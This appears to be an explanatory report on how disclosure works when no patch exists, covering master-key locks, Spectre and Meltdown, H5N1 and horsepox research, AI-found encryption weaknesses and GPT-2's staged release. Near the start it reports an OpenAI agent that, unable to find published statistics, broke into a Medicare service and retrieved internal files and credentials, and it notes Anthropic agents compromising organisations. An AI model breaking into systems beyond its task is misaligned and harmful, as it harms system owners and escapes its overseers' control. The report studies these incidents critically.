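If an image model produces sexual images of children, keeping a copy as evidence may be a crime even with the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems included a warning about this. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and directs people to the relevant authorities.

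### A break-in that OpenAI reported like a bug

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. When the agent had trouble finding them, it broke into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

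Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
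| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the e-mail |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about the breach |

OpenAI's e-mail came 83 days after the break-in and about four weeks after the company had recorded it. It went to an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". It was fairly normal as a bug report, since OpenAI privately told the owner what the flaw allowed and offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw. Someone who has only noticed a flaw can reasonably take a little time to write a careful report, but once an intruder has entered a system, the owner needs to know at once so that it can check what the intruder saw or changed.

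Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. The company later admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its account was still inaccurate after the wait. OpenAI said in its September e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but by the end of the month the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

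Existing rules did not fit this case well. Disclosure policies tell a finder how to report a flaw, while data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. European law, for instance, gives that organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about most breaches of personal data. Lawmakers had little reason to set a deadline for the intruder, because intruders don't normally report their own breaches.

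OpenAI therefore decided for itself whom to tell and when. It judged another incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, not serious enough to disclose because the agents' activity seemed consistent with public access. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but it has not said which ones.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help Australia work out how AI developers and governments should handle such cases. An obvious start would be a short deadline that begins when the company discovers the break-in. Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws already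 under attack, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning forward by three weeks.

A deadline for OpenAI would not have prevented the delay at Services Australia. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked the public inbox only once a day, and OpenAI's e-mail went unnoticed for about a day and a half.

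## What can disclosure achieve when there is no patch?

Some weaknesses have no patch because they are in a lock already fitted to a door, a chip inside a computer, or the human body. In the earlier example, publishing a flaw that nobody could fix was worthwhile only if it led people to take other precautions. Locks, processors, viruses and encryption have each led to disputes over what those precautions are and whether they come in time.

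### Master keys

In many offices and schools, each room has its own key and a master key opens every door. *Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze, 2002) showed how someone with the key to one room could make the master. Each pin in the lock accepts two heights, one for the room's key and one for the master, and the attacker can find the master's heights one pin at a time. A lock with five pins and seven possible heights has 16,807 possible keys, but testing the pins separately takes at most 30 attempts. The attacker needs only some blank keys and a metal file, and does nothing at the door that would look suspicious.

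After newspapers reported the story in January 2003, locksmiths sent Blaze angry e-mails calling him irresponsible. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, both locksmiths and criminals already knew the method. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote that trade courses taught it. At one annual convention in Las Vegas, he and other locksmiths had worked out their hotel's master key from four or five ordinary ones.

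In his reply, *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) said that he had actually rediscovered the attack. He was more critical of the locksmith trade in a mailing-list discussion, *Master Key Copying Revealed*, where he complained that people had been finding the method for about 100 years but had kept it secret or passed it on as folklore. Locks that resisted the attack existed, but they had failed commercially because neither buyers nor many locksmiths knew why anyone would need them.

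Sassaman (2003) described the opposing view in the same discussion, that users are not the best judges of the threats they face and that someone who doesn't need a high-security lock may waste money on one after reading about an attack. Cohen (2003) asked Blaze whether he had studied the cost of better locks and how burglars usually get in. These are good questions, since Victorian safe-breakers mostly ignored lock-picking even after Hobbs made it famous. But some thieves did use master keys. Schneier on Security's *Locks and Full Disclosure* describes one who made a master key for a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars.

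An owner could replace the locks or take the most valuable rooms out of the master-key system. Blaze also suggested cheaper countermeasures but expected them to give only limited protection. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners took any of these measures. Publication probably helped people choosing locks for a new building most, because they could pick a resistant design with little extra trouble. A university with thousands of old locks had to spend a lot of money or live with the risk.

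### Spectre and Meltdown

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in a small, fast memory called the cache. A program can detect those traces by measuring how long it takes to read data. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks that use these traces. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, mainly on Intel chips, some dating from 1995. Spectre made other programs leak their own secrets, and it affected nearly every modern processor.

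Jann Horn of Project Zero had reported the flaws to the chip makers on 1 June 2017. The usual 90-day deadline was 30 August, but Project Zero agreed to wait, and the flaws stayed secret for 216 days. Meanwhile, two other teams found Meltdown, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. Apparently nobody had noticed the flaws for two decades, and then several groups found them within months of each other, as with Heartbleed.

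The long secrecy gave programmers time to change how operating systems separate their own memory from that of other programs. Linux developers had to make that change in public, and outsiders noticed their unusual hurry. In late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's chips did not need the change, which hinted at the cause. The Register, a technology news site, published an outline of the problem on 2 January, and the companies brought their announcement forward by six days.

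Many people who had to respond learned of the flaws from the news. Intel had told some large customers but not the US government's cybersecurity officials. CERT/CC at first advised people to replace their processors, then changed this to installing updates. Replacing the processors would have removed the flaws, but there were hardly any unaffected ones to buy.

The updates stopped Meltdown fairly well, but they slowed many tasks by a few per cent and some by far more. Spectre was harder to stop because programmers had to protect many separate pieces of software. Intel also issued updates for the chips' built-in instructions, but these updates made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing them. Browser makers gave web pages a less precise clock, and Google's Chrome began to keep each website in a separate process so that one site could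 reach less of another's data.

Intel began selling chips with built-in protection against Meltdown in late 2018, but older chips stayed in use for years, and one form of Spectre still needs software defences. Researchers have also continued to find related flaws, including Downfall, which Intel kept secret for nearly a year before its publication in 2023.

There are few signs that criminals used Spectre or Meltdown on a large scale. The defences may have discouraged them, or they may have found it easier to trick people into giving up their passwords. Either way, seven months of secrecy gave most people a usable defence before attackers had the details. A 90-day deadline might have led to a worse one, since some updates were still unreliable after seven months.

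### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though mild cases probably went uncounted. It did not spread easily from person to person.

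That December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board wanted the full version shared privately with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

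The plan for private sharing failed. Nobody had a system for deciding who around the world should get the details, or for stopping those people from passing them on. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions of the papers and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers came out in full within three months.

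People who favoured publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu could watch for the same changes in wild viruses, and that vaccine researchers could prepare. This argument is strongest for a natural pandemic, where there is no attacker to learn from the paper. A virus can evolve the ability to spread between people whether or not anyone publishes, so publication could only help.

But a malicious reader could learn from the paper too. A vaccine takes months to make and longer to reach billions of people, so defenders could not respond as quickly as React's programmers did. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch also doubted that such experiments would provide much warning, arguing that surveillance was too thin and the meaning of particular changes too uncertain.

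The dispute over horsepox was similar. A Canadian team led by David Evans rebuilt this relative of smallpox from synthetic DNA and published the work in January 2018, after other journals had turned it down. Evans hoped the work would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. He also thought experts already knew that a virus could be rebuilt this way, since another group had made synthetic poliovirus in 2002, but that governments needed to stop assuming nobody could bring smallpox back.

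Critics replied that the world already had smallpox vaccines, so the benefit was small, while the paper could make it easier to recreate a disease that had killed about 30% of its victims. Evans's point about governments also didn't require publishing the methods. *Science* had reported the result six months before the paper appeared, and that report was enough to alert officials to the danger.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and co-authors, recommends that scientists think about such dangers before doing an experiment. It also suggests weighing how much the information would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. This is close to Swire's comparison of attackers and defenders, but the paper applies it before anyone has made the discovery. By the time the US board saw the H5N1 papers, Fouchier had already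 described his results at a conference.

One of their cases shows that withholding information can also do harm. In 2013 Californian researchers announced what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Government scientists later found that one did. The secrecy had made this harder for other laboratories to discover, so people worried about the toxin for longer than necessary.

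### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

When a browser connects to a bank, they must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, and the bank must prove its identity with a digital signature. Both steps rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The RSA method, for example, multiplies large prime numbers, while newer, more efficient methods use elliptic curves. If someone finds a quick way to reverse one of these calculations, no vendor can fix the problem with a patch, and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another.

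On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported the move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

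Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

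On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both companies also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and planned to finish the critical systems sooner.

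Many people confused these findings with four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November, but the companies say the two are unrelated. Lattices are the mathematical basis of the main post-quantum standards, and one of the papers describes a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems. The NCSC judged that the attack would need resources far beyond any realistic future computer (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Anthropic could therefore publish the method in full, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government, without giving attackers anything they could use.

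### Announcing the danger and withholding the method

For the undisclosed weaknesses, the companies and agencies told people that a danger existed and what to do about it, but not how the attack worked. Unlike in coordinated disclosure, they set no date for publishing the details.

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to explain why this might work. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to migrate, and z the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so some secrets will leak if

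x + y > z.

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for eight years and attackers will have a practical attack in 12 years. If the clinic takes five years to migrate, the records it sends in the fifth year will leak too early. If it takes three years, none will. Announcing the danger helps by making organisations hurry, which lowers y, the migration time. But if publishing the method brought the attack forward to year six, even the records the clinic sent today would leak too early, however fast it migrated. Withholding the method is meant to prevent that fall in z, the time until an attack is practical.

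The announcement may still lower z a little, because it tells other researchers that there is something to find, just as a hint told Chainguard's team that there was something to find in PHP. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged that labs outside the US are also doing research. OpenAI had reportedly told its researchers to stop this kind of mathematics. Schneier (2026) expected that restriction to help for only a few months, until open-weight models caught up (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

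Useful advice also gives clues about what is being kept secret. The NSA gave operators a list of algorithms to look for, including all but two of the elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) inferred from this list within hours that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened the widely used 256-bit curves. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the warning mentioned no advance in quantum computing. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same larger curves and RSA keys, so its new list would probably have looked much the same even without a new attack.

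Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of those curves, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use the word for any method that turns out weaker than they expected. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2^128 steps. A hypothetical attack taking 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would certainly call the curve broken. Yet even a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete it. Without knowing how many steps the reported break takes, outsiders can't judge how serious it is.

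Without that number, organisations could not tell how urgent the problem was. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been part of the briefings, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. He later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) calls not very clear. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and shares in security companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement of 5 December as partly an attempt to clear up the week's mixed messages.

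The official timetables differed too. OpenAI and Anthropic, who knew the details, gave themselves until mid-2027. The NCSC kept its existing target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that a US order from June 2026 had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. The two companies may find it easier to change their systems than a government does, but a hospital reading all this could not tell whether they were hurrying for that reason or because they knew of a danger.

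Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that panic would cause a rushed upgrade, which would cost more and break important systems. As he understood it, the outside experts who knew the details had promised to keep quiet, so the public depended heavily on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them for spying. There is no public evidence that it had, but outsiders can't rule it out. He thought the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

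Others can check a claimed attack to some extent without its finder publishing the method. If the attack is practical, the finder can break a test key that outsiders created. If running it would take too many resources, a few independent cryptographers could examine the method and publish an estimate of the resources needed. Whitehouse's confirmation was a weaker form of such a review, because it came from a close partner of the NSA and included no estimate.

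### A replacement that already existed

The warning was useful mainly because people had spent more than ten years preparing for a different threat. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not moved to save their money and prepare for methods that could resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, ran an open competition to develop these methods and released the first standards in 2024.

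According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption protected about 70% of British internet traffic by December 2026. Automatic updates will extend it to much of the rest without users doing anything. The NSA dropped its objection to hybrid methods because they were the most widely available option. These methods combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, so an attacker has to break both.

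If OpenAI and Anthropic had found the same weaknesses in 2014, the agencies could have warned people but would have had no replacement to recommend. Keeping the finding secret while researchers developed one might have been better, though it would have had to stay secret for years.

Migration can't protect traffic that someone recorded before the switch. How much that matters depends on how long the information must stay secret. Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to protect some information for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind who reads his Amazon purchases by then. Signatures are also slow to replace. Hurst explains that a browser remains exposed to forgeries under an old signing method until it stops trusting that method, even if it also trusts a new one. Some devices can't change the method they use to verify updates unless their owner replaces the circuit board.

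Governments can take a long time to act. Hurst notes that US agencies had until December 2009 to add signatures to their internet address records, but nearly 17 years later some federal domains still had none.

The replacement might also have flaws. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier at first, because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for less time, so AI might break them more easily. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's lattice results and remained confident in its standards. As Valsorda argues, the lattice papers are some reassurance because they show that AI companies are attacking the new methods and that these results are the best they have found. But it would be unwise to build systems that can only ever use one method. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends making algorithms easy to change as part of the migration.

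### What took the place of a patch

| | Master keys | Spectre and Meltdown | H5N1 and horsepox | Encryption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did finders reveal? | A full method | Full methods, after a delay | Full methods, after a dispute | The danger, without the method |
| Who heard first? | Some locksmiths and criminals already knew | Chip makers and large technology companies | Journal reviewers, advisers and conference audiences | The US government |
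| What could defenders do? | Replace locks or limit master keys | Install partial fixes, then buy new chips | Watch for dangerous viruses and prepare vaccines | Switch to post-quantum methods |
| How long did it take? | Unknown; owners replaced locks one building at a time | Seven months for the first defences, years for new chips | Years, with no complete defence | Ten years of preparation; migration continues |
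| Would attackers have learned it anyway? | Many already had | Probably, as several teams found it within months | Uncertain for people; nature might produce similar flu viruses | Probably, as two companies found weaknesses separately |

Migration was the most effective substitute for a patch, provided a replacement existed before the announcement. The encryption case is the clearest example, although it is too recent to show how many organisations will finish migrating in time. Unlike the partial fixes for Spectre, a completed migration removes the weakness from all new traffic.

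Redesign also works, but it usually helps future buyers rather than current owners. Intel's customers got safer chips when they next bought a computer. Lock-makers had designed resistant locks long before Blaze's paper, but the locks failed commercially because too few people knew of the danger. Disclosure can help by giving buyers a reason to pay for the better design.

Restricted access mostly gives defenders time. Engineers used that time to write defences against Spectre and Meltdown, and organisations can use it to migrate to new encryption. The restrictions on the H5N1 papers failed because nobody had arranged in advance who would receive the details. Even if the restrictions had worked, building a general defence would have taken far longer than a few months.

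Monitoring was the weakest substitute for a patch on its own, though it can help when someone is ready to act on an alarm. A laboratory that spots a dangerous flu strain can alert vaccine makers, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order. But monitoring can't detect an eavesdropper who recorded an encrypted message years ago and decrypts it in private.

The case for publishing a method is weakest for engineered pathogens, because people can't change their immune systems the way banks can change their encryption. A vaccine protects people only after it has been developed and has reached them. Until then, health officials can usually prepare from a warning, and most have no use for the method.

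## Does showing a dangerous AI capability early work like disclosing a flaw?

AI researchers borrowed the security argument in 2019, in a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs about almost anything. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news or fake product reviews, so when it announced GPT-2 that February, it kept the full model private and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

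OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the pauses left time to study the risks and benefits before the next version came out.

The comparison with software was always loose. When Davidson reported the React flaw privately, the delay gave the React team time to write a patch. OpenAI's delay didn't give anyone time to prepare a similar fix, because no company could change people's tendency to believe what they read.

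### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's critics also used the security precedent, mostly to argue against the delay. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built their own copy of GPT-2 and published it in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that withholding a model works only if it is difficult to replicate. Gokaslan also complained about the delay in an interview for Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), saying that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Project Zero allowed vendors 90 days at the time, while OpenAI took about nine months to release the full model.

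The students also had to recreate GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI had kept private. Their version was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Their work showed that secrecy was futile and also weakened it further, since the next person wouldn't have to recreate the data.

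Not everyone who could copy the model published it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich announced plans to release a full-sized copy on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. The student later decided not to release it.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built a model called Grover specifically to write fake news. They published the code, gave the largest version to researchers who e-mailed them, and released it to everybody several months later. Zellers argued that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy was a poor defence. People on Bugtraq had made similar arguments for disclosing software flaws.

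Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When he published his team's model later that year, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness, since researchers needed access to guard against misuse. He may have changed his mind. But if a model should be released whether or not it is dangerous, the case for release depends little on the security argument.

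OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that when OpenAI was preparing to release the full GPT-2 model, it knew of five other groups that had replicated it and had found no malicious use of the versions already out. OpenAI released the full model partly to help people detect GPT-2's output. The five replications support Gokaslan's view that the delay could not have lasted. The lack of known misuse is harder to interpret, because GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing, and anyone who did misuse it had no reason to tell OpenAI. Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison,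 2024).

### Who learns something new, and who can use it?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had adopted conclusions that made sense for software without checking whether they held for AI. Like Swire, they compared what attackers gain with what defenders gain, but they divided the comparison into smaller questions.

Attackers might get the knowledge even if nobody publishes it, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often add that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it, and suggest that researchers consider what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a field that can agree on rules, but it helps less if a competitor abroad will publish anyway.

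To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and have any money or equipment the attack requires. They can sometimes use defensive research too, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it.

Publication helps moderately capable attackers most, because beginners can't apply the research and the most capable attackers could have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what researchers publish. Finished exploit code extends it down to script kiddies, while an idea that only a few of the world's best scientists could have had extends it up to skilled attackers who would not have thought of it. Publishing a model's trained parameters mainly helps people who could not afford to train one. So even if foreign spies already have a capability, publishing it can still help the many attackers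 with less talent and computing power.

A warning likewise helps defenders only if they don't already know about the danger. Software contains many hidden flaws, so each report is news to somebody, but some kinds of AI misuse are so obvious that another warning adds nothing. Even a new warning helps only if it gets more people working on a solution, a solution is possible, and it reaches the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe give nuclear engineering as an extreme case, where a centrifuge blueprint helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

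Software does well on most of these questions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. The studies of Heartbleed and of neglected websites suggest that installation is less reliable than this implies, but software is still easier to repair than most things.

AI misuse often exploits people's habits rather than flaws in software. In 2019 criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. According to the victim's insurer, the head of a British energy company thought he was talking to his boss at the parent company and sent €220,000. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful many times a day and which no vendor can replace with a software update. Software might detect a fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary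 calls, pay for the computing, and deal with genuine callers flagged by mistake.

Some researchers proposed warning society that more of what people read would be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is tiring and can make people distrust true information too. Blaze's readers could buy a better lock, but newspaper readers who learn that any article might be fake can buy little to protect themselves.

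Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that can be misused will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This is a reasoned guess, because they did not measure the factors behind it. It is also mainly about publishing the research itself, whereas a warning that leaves out the method gives attackers much less help.

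### The case for letting people see it early

The best argument for exposing a dangerous capability early is that it might otherwise become cheap to obtain before anyone has prepared for it. After GPT-2, OpenAI expanded staged release into a general policy called *iterative deployment*. It releases successive models to the public as they improve, instead of building a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. In 2023 it argued that gradual change gives people and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it, and that real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss.

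ChatGPT got schools and governments to think about AI, but attention is only the second step in exposure hardening. OpenAI also has a financial reason to release its models, since it sells access to them. The argument for showing capabilities early weakens if a company withholds its strongest systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public then sees only some of the progress.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could provide the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had used. As costs fall, rules for developers have to cover more and more people, so Bernardi and colleagues want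 society to adapt as well, just as coastal towns build sea walls while governments try to cut emissions.

They describe three points at which people other than the developer can step in. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing e-mails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details. It can stop the attack from succeeding by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. And it can reduce the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so the thief doesn't know which ones to believe.

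Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful near cars. Such measures rarely appear by themselves. The example supports preparing early, but it also suggests that exposing a danger achieves little unless somebody organises a response.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that each new leading model costs more than the last, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the worry is that AI could help a novice attack the power grid, society has to deal with models that can do that, however much more capable the best models are by then.

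Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, and software companies could build the best available models into defensive products. Better forecasts and modest delays in releasing open models can both usefully lengthen the buffer, but trying to keep a capability scarce forever would require ever more intrusive controls. Toner writes that if making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium.

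Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. Several new dangers might also arrive together. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

### How long does secrecy last?

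The research group Epoch AI published an estimate in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by 6-7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate rests on an index that combines several tests of hacking skill. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similar scores for two closed OpenAI models, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

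Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give shorter lags for general ability.

| Source | Open-weight models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
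| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Barry's estimate of six or seven months slightly overstates how long defenders had, because it looks back from October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 around the end of August, about five months after closed models reached the same level. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also put the gap at about five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Mythos still scored five points higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index.

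The next gap could be longer or shorter. Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results could not predict how soon open models would match them. Still, these figures suggest that if a company keeps a hacking capability private, open models will match it within months.

Those months help only if defenders can use them. Project Glasswing gave large companies early access to Mythos, and some of them repaired hundreds of flaws. But by early November, two months after GLM-5.3 came out, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Organisations needed a median of 43 days to repair a flaw already under attack, so they could not rebuild their defences in five months. A hospital with old equipment and a fixed annual budget may not be able to order replacements in that time.

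Governments can waste the time too. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

Withholding a model may delay attackers, but keeping quiet about what it can do delays defenders, who don't start preparing until they hear about the capability. If the developer says nothing for three of the five months, defenders lose more than half of the time it was trying to give them.

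### Flaw, vendor, patch, deadline and update channel

The table compares the parts of an ordinary disclosure with three AI capabilities.

| | The React flaw | Finding software bugs | Imitating voices | Helping to design pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Unsafe code in one library | Undiscovered flaws in most software | People trust familiar voices | People can catch diseases |
| Vendor | The React team | Thousands of companies and volunteers | Banks, employers and families | Health agencies, drug makers and laboratory suppliers |
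| Patch | One code change | Many code changes, or safer languages | Calling back on a known number | Vaccines, protective equipment and checks on suspicious orders |
| Deadline | The finder's publication date | The arrival of similar open models | Already past | Unknown |
| Update channel | A new version of the software | New versions, where owners install them | Training and new office rules | Factories, clinics and public health campaigns |

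The AI developer resembles the finder more than the vendor. It can restrict its own model, but it can't patch other people's servers or change how a family answers the phone. Davidson could report privately to Meta, but an AI developer has no single party to tell, so it has to make a public announcement that thousands of people must interpret for themselves.

Deadlines also work differently. A finder can give a vendor extra time, but nobody chose the date when open-weight models would match Mythos, and nobody could postpone it for a hospital that needed another month. Organisations also don't face the threat of bad publicity, because nobody publishes a list of those that weren't ready. Unprepared organisations learn that they are late when somebody attacks them, which is roughly how users learned about flaws under CERT/CC's old policy of waiting for vendors.

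### Bugs, voices and pathogens

Of the dangerous AI capabilities, finding software bugs fits the precedent best. Defenders can run the same tool on their own code, and most of the bugs it finds can be patched. The attackers who benefit most are probably criminals who can run a program but could not have found a flaw themselves.

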